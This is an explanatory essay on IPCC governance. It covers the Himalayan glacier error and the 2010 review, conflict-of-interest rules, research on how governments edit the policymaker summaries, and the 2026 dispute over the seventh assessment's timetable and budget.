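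IPCC authors must describe policy options without recommending any, and this has become harder. O'Reilly and colleagues describe how the panel turned more towards solutions around the time of the 2015 Paris Agreement. If governments have already agreed on a temperature limit and there are only a few ways to meet it, even a neutral description of them can read like advice.

The rule is also easier to apply to reports than to people. The InterAcademy Council heard complaints that public statements by IPCC leaders seemed to support specific climate policies. It warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility", because audiences might mistake a leader's opinion for the panel's official position even if the leader said it was personal.

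### The glacier error and the 2010 review

In early 2010 critics publicised an error in the second working group's 2007 report for the fourth assessment. The report gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 or sooner if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. This claim came from a 2005 document by the conservation group WWF, not from peer-reviewed research.

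The InterAcademy Council could trace how the claim had survived review because the IPCC had kept the reviewers' comments. Six experts reviewed that section of the first draft, and none criticised it. On the second draft, the ecologist David Saltz noticed that the glaciers were predicted to disappear by 2035 in one sentence but to shrink to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035 in the next. Hayley Fowler, who studied the region's climate, cited evidence that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were expanding. The authors noted that they had missed Saltz's point and had been unable to get the papers Fowler cited. The review editors did not make them resolve either problem.

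India's government was more effective. It objected to what it called a "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary and asked the authors to provide a reference or delete it. They removed the boxed text and shortened the section, and the final summary did not include the 2035 claim. The claim remained in the chapter, where scientists had the final say. This is only one case, but it shows that government review can make a report more accurate as well as more political.

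The panel handled the discovery badly. Its official statement came more than a month after the error had become widely known, and did not make clear whether there had been a mistake or whether the panel would correct it. Trust in climate science was already under strain because critics claimed that private emails between climate scientists, released without permission, showed attempts to misrepresent data. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency examined the second working group's report and concluded that the errors did not affect the assessment's key findings.

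Critics also argued that the chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had a conflict of interest because he advised energy companies and sat on their boards. His own research institute commissioned a review from the accounting firm KPMG, which found no evidence that he had profited personally. But the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders, so there was no agreed standard for judging him.

In March 2010 Pachauri and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked the InterAcademy Council to review the panel's procedures. A committee of twelve led by Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, completed the review in about four months. It did not examine the climate science. More than 400 people contributed through meetings, interviews and a questionnaire. They were not a random sample, so their answers are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it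 did.

The committee concluded that the process had succeeded overall but needed stronger management and better enforcement of its own rules. Line-by-line approval drew more concerns and suggestions than any other step. Most respondents thought it important that governments stand behind the findings, but many feared that late changes to the wording were politically motivated. Meetings often ended with an all-night session, which favoured large delegations and people with stamina. The committee suggested that governments might approve the summary section by section instead, to save time and reduce opportunities for political interference. But its only formal recommendation on approval was that governments send written comments before the meeting.

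### Which reforms the panel accepted

The IPCC (2012) announced that it had completed its reforms and that it had adopted most of the recommendations. The most important decisions were these:

| InterAcademy Council recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Create an executive committee with three independent members, including people from outside climate science | Created the committee without the independent members |
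| Elect a senior scientist as executive director | Declined, and kept an appointed head of the secretariat |
| Limit the chair and co-chairs to one assessment | Adopted for later elections, but the panel can allow a second term |
| Set formal criteria for choosing authors | Adopted |
| Strengthen the rules on sources without peer review | Adopted, and ruled out blogs, social media and, in general, newspapers |
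| Encourage review editors to use their full authority | Issued new guidance and allowed up to four editors per chapter |
| Have governments comment on summaries in writing before approval | Adopted, which largely wrote existing practice into the rules |
| Introduce a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted in 2011 |
| Complete a communications strategy | Adopted in 2012 |

The panel was more willing to tighten the rules for authors than to change who ran the organisation. The InterAcademy Council had argued that outsiders would make the executive committee more credible and independent. But the IPCC (2011) decided in Abu Dhabi that the committee would consist of the chair, the vice-chairs and the co-chairs, with senior staff as advisers. The panel also kept an appointed head of the secretariat, citing normal UN practice. Some delegates worried that single terms would harm continuity,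 according to BBC News' *Climate panel agrees 'milestone' reforms, defers others*. This concern may explain why the panel allowed exceptions.

Governments made these decisions themselves. An outside review could put pressure on the panel, but only its member governments could change the rules. They supplied 276 of the 331 participants in Abu Dhabi, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011).

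The panel went further than the InterAcademy Council had asked in one respect, by adopting a formal procedure for investigating and correcting errors in published reports. According to the IPCC's own account of the reforms, the council had discussed how to handle such errors but made no explicit recommendation. If someone had reported the glacier error under the new procedure, the executive committee would have been responsible for overseeing the response.

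### The conflict-of-interest policy and its limits

The IPCC (2011) task group that drafted the policy looked at the rules international organisations apply to their paid staff. It decided these were inappropriate for volunteer scientists and might discourage them from taking part, so it wrote a policy specifically for the panel.

The IPCC's current conflict of interest policy, which it amended at a meeting in Sofia (IPCC, 2024), applies to Bureau members, lead authors, review editors and the professional staff of the working groups. They must declare significant current interests, such as jobs, consultancies, investments and patents. An interest counts as a conflict if it could significantly impair their objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage. People who do not comply with the policy cannot take part.

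The policy distinguishes conflicts of interest from biases. An economist who has argued for carbon taxes for twenty years has a bias, which the Bureau should balance by choosing other authors with different views. If an economist owns shares in a company that would gain from a particular finding, that is a conflict, and the economist might resolve it by selling the shares or withdrawing from the relevant discussions. The distinction is reasonable because a panel that excluded everyone with strong opinions would lose many of its best experts. But a scientist's reputation can also depend on a finding, and the policy relies mostly on balanced author teams to address that.

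The IPCC largely enforces its conflict-of-interest rules internally. The Bureau members who choose a working group's authors also check those authors' declarations of interests. The Bureau's own interests and difficult cases go to a committee made up of the executive committee and two legal experts from the panel's parent organisations. Members must withdraw from cases about themselves, but they still judge their close colleagues. Independent members on the executive committee would have made this arrangement more convincing.

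The public cannot check the declarations either, because they are confidential and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. The one exception to this confidentiality is for an author who has a conflict that cannot be resolved but can make a unique contribution. The committee may let that author continue if the conflict is manageable, but it must then disclose the conflict and explain its decision.

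The policy also does not cover outside reviewers, contributing authors who supply material for the chapters, or the government delegates who approve the summaries. A delegate from an oil-exporting country can negotiate a sentence about fossil fuels without declaring an interest, because representing that country's interests is part of the job.

Some authors are government employees, which makes it harder to keep the two roles apart. The policy tells authors to avoid approving text on a government's behalf if they helped write it. But it does not address a problem that the InterAcademy Council had raised about approval sessions, where authors may sit next to delegates from their own country. If those delegates want a change that the chapters do not support, an author must either go along with it or publicly oppose their own government, which may also be their employer.

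## How much do governments change the text of IPCC summaries?

Governments change much of the text of IPCC summaries. Most of the changes look like ordinary editing, but governments have also removed findings that might have weakened their position in climate negotiations. The evidence does not support the 2007 claim by John Houghton, a physicist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate science, that nobody had changed the summaries "for political or ideological reasons". *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) cites his claim as an example of how the IPCC's leaders long described the approval process.

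### What happens to a disputed sentence

At an approval session, delegates comment on draft text shown on a screen. Authors on the podium explain the evidence and suggest new wording. If a few delegates still object, they may settle it with the authors in a "huddle" in a corridor. If many object, the chair can send the sentence to a contact group, which may meet for several days, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The plenary accepts the result when nobody asks to speak against it. If there is no compromise, governments can record their disagreement or delete the text. According to De Pryck, who has observed the panel's plenaries, governments are reluctant to see their names in a summary, so deletion can be easier.

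The authors have some power too, because changing a finding without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report of the fifth assessment. The philosopher John Broome, one of its authors, recalled that the authors threatened to resign and that the delegates suddenly became more cooperative. The two sides agreed on a text the next day.

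A minority of governments make most of the interventions. Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, estimates that about 30 of the 100 or so governments at a typical session take an active part. At the sessions for the three main reports of the sixth assessment, the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions. Many countries send only one delegate, who cannot attend the plenary and a contact group at the same time. But three small states, Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago, together made 6 per cent of the interventions, often in support of the report authors.

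Some requests are easy to predict from a country's interests. At the 2022 session on limiting climate change, Saudi Arabia asked at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to lines about cutting emissions. Unabated emissions are those that are not captured and stored, so the word would allow for burning fossil fuels with carbon capture.

### Eight summaries compared with their drafts

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) was the first thorough comparison of drafts and final texts. It covered all eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, comparing the version governments received for comment with the one they approved. All eight grew longer, by 17 to 53 per cent. The average summary in the fifth assessment went from about 8,300 words to 10,500.

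Only four of the eight summaries improved on the Flesch Reading Ease score, which rates text with short words and short sentences as easier. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reported that the process often makes summaries clearer, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The score is also crude, since it doesn't measure whether the sentences make sense together.

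The team examined all 886 changes to the fifth assessment's summary on climate impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of these, about two-thirds, before the session, after reading governments' written comments. The other 288 came during the session. The team assigned each change one or two of eleven purposes. Clarity, scientific rigour and explanation made up half of the purposes assigned to the earlier changes. Changes made during the session more often concerned relevance to policy, fuller lists of examples, or the emphasis and balance of a statement.

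These figures suggest that most government review is careful editing, but they cannot rule out political motives. Political advantage was not one of the eleven purposes, so if a delegate asked for a change of emphasis to protect an industry, the team would have recorded only the change of emphasis. The researchers also had a stake in the answer, because one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary.

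Some passages on politically sensitive subjects grew. In the fifth assessment's summary on climate science, the passage on observed warming grew by 64 per cent, and the passage on an apparent slowdown in warming, which had attracted press attention, more than doubled in length. A box on the central objective of the UN climate treaty grew by a third in the impacts summary, but governments deleted a similar box from the Synthesis Report.

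Governments and authors deleted unusually large amounts of text from two summaries. For every 100 words they added, they deleted 47 from the 2007 summary on impacts and 33 from the 2014 summary on limiting climate change. The 2007 session ran into an extra day, and Hughes reports that some participants called it one of the worst meetings they had ever attended.

### The 2014 deletions

The 2014 summary is the clearest evidence against Houghton's claim. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only developed countries had to cut their emissions. By 2014 governments were negotiating its successor, the Paris Agreement, and many developed countries wanted to end this division. The draft summary included graphs that sorted countries by region and by income. The graphs by income would have drawn attention to rising emissions in countries that had no targets under Kyoto.

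Hughes uses the written comments to show how each side had prepared for the argument. The comments were more about which figures negotiators should see than about whether the figures were right. One said that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of emissions since 1850, so it was biased to say that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change. Another wanted to delete a line stating that Kyoto did not directly regulate developing countries' emissions, which had grown rapidly.

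A contact group met over three days without reaching agreement. Hughes reports that governments then deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs, while Mach and colleagues count three deleted figures and ten deleted figure panels. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. De Pryck adds that governments also argued over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked.

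Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, objected publicly that governments had judged the text by their negotiating positions. Authors complained that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers.

Others responded that the dispute was never purely scientific. Navroz Dubash and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2014, called the grouping of countries perhaps the most contentious issue, because it was linked to what each country would have to do under the new agreement. This partly defends the governments. There is no objective line between rich and poor countries, and choosing to group them by income instead of treaty status has political consequences. But the summary could have shown several groupings side by side. By deleting them all, governments left readers with less information than any one grouping would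 have given.

Governments removed politically awkward material from the sixth assessment too. According to *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025), countries that produce coal, oil and gas got statements that the world must phase out these fuels taken out of the text. A journalist's account in EcoWatch, *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, reports that during the approval of the final synthesis, Finland tried to add a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear.

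Other political objections failed. Saudi Arabia asked to delete "adverse" from a reference to the adverse impacts of climate change, but the word stayed after Denmark and Chile pointed out that governments had approved it before, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*. A more important case is the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, on which the idea depends. *Changing climate change*, a study of the episode, describes how the IPCC authors had expected resistance and had prepared support for the idea in their chapter. The finding survived, and the passage on it grew from 145 words to 275.

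### How much of the 2022 summary changed

In their draft paper *Government Influence in Information Production of International Organizations* (2024), political scientists Patrick Bayer and Lorenzo Crippa studied the 2022 summary on limiting climate change in more detail. They measured how much each paragraph had changed from the IPCC authors' first version. Their score, Levenshtein similarity, takes the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one version into the other, divides that number by the length of the longer version and subtracts the result from 1, so identical texts score 1.

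Suppose a draft reads "Emissions will fall" and the final text reads "Emissions will not fall". The meaning has reversed, but the similarity is still about 0.83 (1 − 4/23), because the change adds only four characters, counting the space, and the longer version has 23. Changing the draft to "Emissions are going to decline" would keep the meaning but score only 0.43.

The average paragraph scored 0.51 after the written review and 0.39 after governments approved it. The written review therefore accounted for most of the change, as it did for the summary that Mach and colleagues examined. These scores reflect a lot of rewriting, but they also fall when text is added. A paragraph that kept every original word and doubled in length would score 0.5, and government comments made this summary much longer, so the final score does not mean that governments replaced 61 per cent of the science. The averages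 also leave out paragraphs that did not appear in all three versions, so they miss the most drastic changes.

Headline statement B.2, for example, received a low score. The draft said that improvements in energy efficiency had failed to make up for growing emissions from fossil fuels and industry. After the written review, the authors toned this down considerably and removed a reference to changes in land use. The plenary then softened it further.

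Bayer and Crippa also asked which governments try hardest to change the text. In the 2024 draft, governments whose economies earned more from oil were more likely to comment on a paragraph. Each extra percentage point of national income from oil was associated with a 1 to 8 percentage point rise in the chance of a comment, depending on what else the researchers took into account. Most of their estimates for coal also showed a rise.

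The latest version of the study, the working paper *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025), uses a country's oil wealth per person instead. Its model predicts about three comments on each section from a country like Spain, which has almost no oil, nine from Norway and 13 from Saudi Arabia. The Saudi prediction has a wide range of uncertainty, from about six to 29, and is probably too high. The researchers' later dataset, which leaves out some comments, has 202 from Saudi Arabia, or about five per section.

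Interests other than oil also mattered. Countries with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on carbon capture, and countries with large farm sectors on land use. Two comments on one draft sentence show how interests can conflict. The sentence said that industry would need carbon capture "for remaining CO2", meaning emissions left after other cuts. Norway, a major oil and gas producer, asked the authors to delete those words. The deletion would have suggested a wider role for the technology. Saint Lucia, a small island state, asked for a warning about the technology's drawbacks.

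The study measures how often governments try to change the text, not whether they succeed. Bayer and Crippa stress that a government with an interest in a subject is not necessarily acting in bad faith, since it may know about local conditions missing from a global report.

### Which comments succeed

*The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) compares governments' comments on a draft of about 40 pages with the changes that IPCC authors made before the plenary. Governments sent 4,954 comments. The analysis covers 3,646 of them, excluding grammar corrections, comments from the EU, and comments that made several points or referred to several passages. IPCC authors incorporated 31 per cent of the comments, and 8 per cent led to a deletion.

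In one successful comment, the United States asked for clarification of a figure showing that solar panels and onshore wind turbines had similar total capacity, although wind supplied about twice as large a share of the world's electricity. It suggested that the caption say so if the difference came from how much of its capacity each technology used in practice. The authors rewrote the caption to say that the same installed capacity produces about twice as much electricity from wind as from solar. The change helped readers and benefited no particular country.

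A comment from Saudi Arabia was more political. The draft said that without stronger policies, emissions would rise and lead to warming of 2.4°C to 3.5°C by 2100. Saudi Arabia called this "policy prescriptive", pointed out that the scenarios rested on many assumptions besides policy, and asked for a rewrite. The point about assumptions was fair, but the sentence was within the IPCC's rules because it described what would happen under current policies and did not tell governments to change them. The authors did not incorporate the comment.

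The researchers counted a comment as successful if it led to any change that addressed its point, however small. The American comment therefore counts towards the 31 per cent, as would one that removed an awkward but accurate finding. The acceptance rate measures how responsive the authors were, not the extent of political interference.

### Do authors favour their own governments?

Crippa and Bayer found that a country's comments on a passage were more likely to succeed if some of the passage's authors worked in that country. They compared comments on the same passage and adjusted for each country's overall success rate. Their model predicted a 43 per cent chance of success if the author team included no university academics from the commenting country, and 63 per cent if such academics made up about a third of the team.

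It is unusual for one country to supply a third of a paragraph's authors. In a more typical example, British academics made up 12 per cent of the authors behind a paragraph on energy demand. That share raised a British comment's estimated chance of success by about 9 percentage points. The effect on deletions was smaller and less certain. Countries can also succeed without authors of their own, as Belgium and Saint Lucia did.

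The researchers doubt that governments put pressure on authors. They reason that authors employed by ministries would be the most likely to yield to such pressure, but the study found no clear effect for authors who worked outside universities and research institutes. However, the estimated effect for these authors was about two-thirds as large as for academics, and it was less precise, perhaps because there were few of them. The data therefore cannot show that the two groups behave differently, which weakens the researchers' argument.

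Crippa and Bayer think that academics have career reasons to please their own governments. Governments appoint experts to national commissions, nominate people for international posts, and decide which fields receive research money. An IPCC summary that highlights a field can help justify spending on it, so an academic who works on carbon removal might gladly accept a comment from their government asking for more on the subject, without any pressure.

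They tested parts of this explanation in a survey of 225 authors from the fifth and sixth assessments, 19 per cent of those they invited. Two-thirds said that IPCC reports influence national research priorities and funding. About a quarter said they had become authors partly to improve their chances of later academic or political appointments. Almost half had felt a conflict between protecting the report's integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one. These answers show that the incentives exist, but not that authors act on them when handling comments.

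The survey also contained an experiment that came closer to testing this. It showed 167 authors six invented draft statements, each with a comment from a government. Half of the comments came from the author's own government, and authors were no more likely to accept these than the others. The estimated effect was slightly negative, but detecting an effect of that size reliably would have required about 400 authors.

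Crippa and Bayer suggest that authors behaved differently because they had no chapter to justify their decisions and could not share responsibility with a team. This explanation is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. It would be more convincing if they had predicted the difference in advance, or repeated the experiment with teams and a real chapter.

There is a simpler explanation for the pattern in the real comments. Hughes reports that well-resourced governments consult outside experts before they settle their position on a summary. If Britain has strong researchers on energy demand, some will probably become IPCC authors and others will help the government write good comments on the subject. British comments on energy demand would then succeed more often because they were better. The analysis accounts for some countries writing better comments in general, but not for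 their writing better comments on particular subjects. It also adjusts for the length, readability and technical vocabulary of comments, but these are poor guides to whether a comment is right.

These studies also miss anything that authors left out before governments saw the draft. De Pryck notes that authors use earlier comments to predict which statements will cause trouble, and that this can lead them to censor themselves. (A later section deals with the separate possibility that scientists understate risks out of their own caution.)

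### Is approval worth the cost?

The main argument for approval is that governments find it hard to dispute a text they have agreed to. Geden (2025) writes that negotiators at UN climate talks usually do not question the approved view. Delegates can argue about who should cut emissions without first arguing about whether the planet is warming. Campaign groups have also used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits, where government approval helps.

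Approval can also improve the text. De Pryck, who is critical of parts of the process, thinks most government comments make summaries clearer and sometimes give abstract statements a needed "reality check". For example, India's objection to an erroneous claim about Himalayan glaciers kept it out of the 2007 summary. Field, who has seen the process as both a co-chair and a researcher, told Inside Climate News that it was "a little jewel" and the only place where scientists could try out their explanations on governments.

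Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the UK's Met Office, told the Science Media Centre that authors respond to comments according to their scientific merit. Authors also keep control of the chapters, so material that governments delete from a summary can remain there. This safeguard is important but limited, because few people other than specialists and students read a whole chapter.

The ownership that governments gain by approving a summary also has limits. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the record state that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the same report. The case for ownership rests mostly on the judgement of people who have taken part in approval sessions or studied them,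 so its benefits are harder to measure than its drawbacks, which are visible in the deleted text.

Line-by-line approval seems to work well for findings about the climate itself, where authors can point to evidence and governments have often settled for longer explanations. It works worst when a finding bears directly on a current negotiation, as the grouping of countries did in 2014. For such cases, David Victor and colleagues proposed giving more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments do not edit line by line. Mike Hulme and others suggested moving the most contentious political questions to separate bodies that governments do not control. Either change would protect the findings from deletion but make them easier for governments to ignore.

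## What happens when governments disagree over the IPCC's schedule and budget?

When governments cannot agree on a schedule for IPCC reports, the reports are usually late. The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023, and by December 2026 governments still had not set dates for its three main reports, although scientists were already writing them. The dispute has made it unlikely that all three will be ready for an international review of climate policy in 2028, though it has not changed their text. It also nearly stopped the panel from spending its own money.

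### Six sessions without a timetable

The review is the second "global stocktake" under the Paris Agreement. Every five years, countries assess their collective progress on climate change, and the results are meant to guide their next emissions targets. The first stocktake, in 2023, drew on the IPCC's sixth assessment. The second will end at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028, after its technical phase closes in June.

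An IPCC assessment takes about seven years, so a fixed seven-year cycle would line up with the stocktake only once every 35 years. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), an account for the campaigning organisation Third World Network, describes three solutions the panel considered in 2017: shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The task group on the subject could not agree on any of them.

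The current dispute began in Istanbul in January 2024. Governments agreed to publish the Synthesis Report in 2029 but set no dates for the three reports it will combine, according to Keating's *Q&A* (2026), a guide to the dispute on the climate news site Carbon Brief. In Sofia that summer, the scientists who co-chair the working groups proposed finishing all three between May and August 2028, but governments did not accept this. Governments again failed to agree on a schedule in February 2025 in Hangzhou, China, at a session that ended more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025).

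The co-chairs offered slightly later dates in Lima in October 2025. IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* reports that governments rejected these too but agreed on a measure that let work continue in 2026. The fifth session, in Bangkok in March 2026, was unlikely to settle the dispute. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that the timetable was not on the provisional agenda, so some members with limited resources stayed away and others had no mandate to negotiate.

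At the sixth session, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates came up with seven options and reduced them to four.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting climate change | Reports out before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
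| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Under all four options, only the report on climate science would come out before the stocktake's technical phase ends. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed publishing all three reports by April 2028, but that proposal was not among the final four options. Governments were therefore arguing over whether the other two reports would at least reach ministers before the summit.

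The panel's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session without a decision. The meeting had run past its closing time, and many delegates from small, vulnerable countries had already had to leave, according to Al-Monitor's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock over key scientific* (2026).

Skea had warned in April that the panel could publish all three reports by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable by the end of 2026. They missed that deadline, and their next chance is a session in Singapore in March 2027. All three reports could still be delivered before the summit, because drafting is under way and the last report in option 1 is not due until 18 months after Singapore. But governments would have to agree there at the first attempt. The report on climate science will more probably arrive in time and at least one of the others will not.

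### How the budget became part of the dispute

The IPCC's Trust Fund depends on voluntary contributions from member governments, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* reports. The fund pays for the secretariat, for meetings and for experts from poorer countries to attend them. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the secretariat is not allowed to use the money it already has, even for everyday work.

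The budget also affects the schedule, because paying for a particular authors' meeting in 2027 makes it easier to finish the report they are writing in 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks reports that some countries objected to budget proposals because they seemed to favour one timetable. Governments left Addis Ababa without a budget for 2027, so parts of the panel's work might have had to stop in January.

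Governments met again online from 1 to 3 December and reached a deal early the next morning. El Folio's *El IPCC aprueba fondos para 2027 y deja su informe sin fecha* (2026) puts the 2027 budget at about 9.4 million Swiss francs, roughly a sixth less than the revised budget for 2026. The new budget keeps the secretariat running but leaves out some author meetings and some preparation for the Synthesis Report. Governments put off deciding the timetable until their meeting in Singapore.

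Skea called the budget a "severe compromise". The IPCC was more positive in its press release, announcing that work could continue on all planned reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the release "misleading" in a *Le Figaro* interview quoted in Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

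Before the deal, opponents of the 2028 dates proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work, according to a French diplomatic source in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. They dropped the proposal when countries from five continents united against it and China changed its position. The source was not neutral, since many European countries want the earlier dates.

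Most African governments had no part in this agreement. More than 30 of them had written to the secretariat to warn about unreliable electricity and internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable places to join from. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries could take part. He said online meetings should not create extra barriers for countries with poor infrastructure.

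Absences from the online meeting weaken the claim that everyone consented to the budget. African governments are divided over the timetable, so the absences did not simply help one side. Meeting online was cheaper and quicker than bringing delegates together again before the end of the year, but the countries that missed the meeting were mostly those whose participation both sides say they want to protect.

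### The arguments for a slower and a faster schedule

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most prominent supporters of a slower schedule. Basu (2026) also names China in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. In Addis Ababa, India argued that a rushed process would leave too little room for scientists from developing countries and their work. It also objected to building the schedule around the stocktake, on the grounds that the panel exists to inform the world about warming in general. Kenya also wanted a timetable that gave developing countries adequate representation.

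Saudi Arabia said that closely spaced approval sessions and overlapping reviews would overwhelm governments with limited capacity. Russia wanted more time for authors to finish their drafts and for governments and experts to review them. It saw minimal risk that authors would drop out during a longer schedule or that the research they cite would go out of date.

The argument about capacity has some merit, because a ministry with two climate specialists might have to check hundreds of pages on impacts while preparing to negotiate a summary on emissions. Option 1 leaves about two months between sessions, but governments have worked to a similarly tight schedule before. In the sixth assessment, they approved the second report in February 2022 and the third in April.

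The countries with the smallest ministries mostly want the faster schedule, even though they would struggle most with a crowded calendar. Basu reports that the Alliance of Small Island States and the group of least developed countries pushed for all three reports by 2028, along with many developed countries. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reports that one Pacific climate envoy called the delay a "travesty" and said that people at home needed the science to save lives. Scientists in these countries may feel differently about having less time to publish and review.

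The scientists leading the reports also recommend 2028. Governments routinely followed such advice in earlier assessments, according to Øvrebø (2026) in *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*. If they do not this time, negotiators at the stocktake may have to rely on the panel's 2022 reports for impacts and ways to cut emissions. Varadhan (2026) notes in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that countries might then plan their next steps without a consensus on questions such as how far some warming can be reversed.

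Critics suspect that some governments want the delay to put off action. Daniela Schmidt, an earth scientist and former IPCC author, told the Science Media Centre that it would "only buy time for those who do not want to implement change". This suspicion is reasonable for Saudi Arabia and Russia, which are major exporters of fossil fuels, but less so for Kenya. Donors could test it by offering to pay for more reviewers and delegates from developing countries. Governments that were mainly worried about participation should then become more willing to accept 2028.

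### Why consensus favours delay

Governments can settle a dispute over a sentence by deleting it and still publish the report, but they have to agree on a publication date. If some want 2028 and others want 2029, the IPCC has no timetable unless someone gives way.

Requiring every government to agree favours those that want more time, because a country that prefers 2029 can block the 2028 schedule simply by continuing to object. Delay also rules out the earlier dates these governments oppose. In Sofia, some governments called for all three reports before June 2028. By the Addis Ababa meeting, a paper prepared for the chair noted that this no longer looked feasible, although nobody had voted against it or shown that it was a bad idea.

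Unlike a deadlock over the schedule, a deadlock over the budget hurts almost everyone. Even a country that wants the reports in 2029 needs a secretariat to produce them. This probably helps explain why governments agreed on the budget in December but not on the schedule. But the countries most anxious to protect the panel would lose the most from a shutdown, so they are under more pressure to accept a smaller budget.

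Under consensus, a government can block a decision without proving bad faith by others or even giving a good reason. This rule protects countries that a majority might otherwise ignore, including small island states in other disputes. Here it has allowed a minority to use up the time the majority's preferred plan required.

### The withdrawal of the United States

The United States has influenced the panel by leaving it. In February 2025 it kept its delegation away from the Hangzhou session, and NASA ended a contract for staff who supported the working group on limiting climate change. Katherine Calvin, a co-chair of that group and NASA's chief scientist at the time, did not attend either. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

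Losing staff had the most direct effect, because each working group relies on one co-chair's country to pay for its support team. When that government leaves, the authors lose the people who organise their meetings and manage review comments, and other donors have to replace them mid-assessment.

The effect of the American withdrawal on the Trust Fund is harder to isolate. The United States had historically been the fund's largest contributor, but its payments were already unreliable. It stopped paying in 2017, during Trump's first term, and European governments helped fill the gap. In Bangkok in March 2026, governments discussed the fund's finances and how to raise money for it, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. The withdrawal makes raising money harder, but it did not cause the December crisis, in which the remaining members withheld permission to spend.

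American scientists can still take part. Universities and the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, set up an alliance to nominate US experts through the route open to observer organisations. The country's absence from approval sessions may matter more in the long run. The United States was one of the most active participants in these sessions during the sixth assessment, and a future administration will find it easier to dismiss summaries that its predecessor had no part in approving.

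A government that withdraws from the IPCC has less control over the panel's schedule than one that stays. Member governments can block a date or a budget line even if they pay nothing into the IPCC's trust fund, but the United States lost that power when it withdrew.

### Possible remedies

Schmidt suggested that the panel could stop waiting for unanimity and "declare that most agree and who blocks". This would do little harm to the panel's legitimacy, because every government would still have a say. Governments seem to dislike being named. In Addis Ababa, India complained that it was unfair to label the timetable options with the names of the countries that supported them. But Saudi Arabia and Russia have openly defended the slower schedule, so publicity alone might not change their positions.

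Voting would be more effective, and the IPCC's governing principles already allow it in some cases. If members cannot reach consensus on a procedural question, the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization apply, and these provide for votes. Opponents would probably dispute whether the timetable counts as procedural and whether consensus was really impossible. A vote could also damage the panel's legitimacy. If India, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia lost, the losing governments would represent more than a third of humanity. They could also retaliate during the approval of the summaries, when the panel would still need their cooperation.

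A fixed timetable would set the dates before anyone knew whether the findings would be awkward. The panel could tie each assessment to the stocktake, but that would bind it to one treaty, which India objects to, and five-year cycles would put more strain on unpaid authors. A milder rule would use the co-chairs' schedule unless governments agreed on another. Governments would then need consensus to delay an assessment, but not to keep it on schedule. They would lose some control over their own workload, so the rule should guarantee a minimum gap between reviews. Since governments used to follow the scientists' advice, this seems the best option for the timetable.

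Assessed contributions, which the UN uses for its regular budget, would require each member to pay a share based largely on its wealth. The panel would depend less on a few rich donors, which should make it more legitimate. But poorer countries would also have to pay, and large contributors might demand more influence in return. Some members might still not pay, as the UN's own cash shortages show. Assessed contributions would not have prevented the December crisis either, because the plenary would still have had to approve the spending. To address that problem, the panel could let the previous year's budget continue until governments agree on a new one. Members would already have approved those sums once, so the panel would lose little legitimacy.

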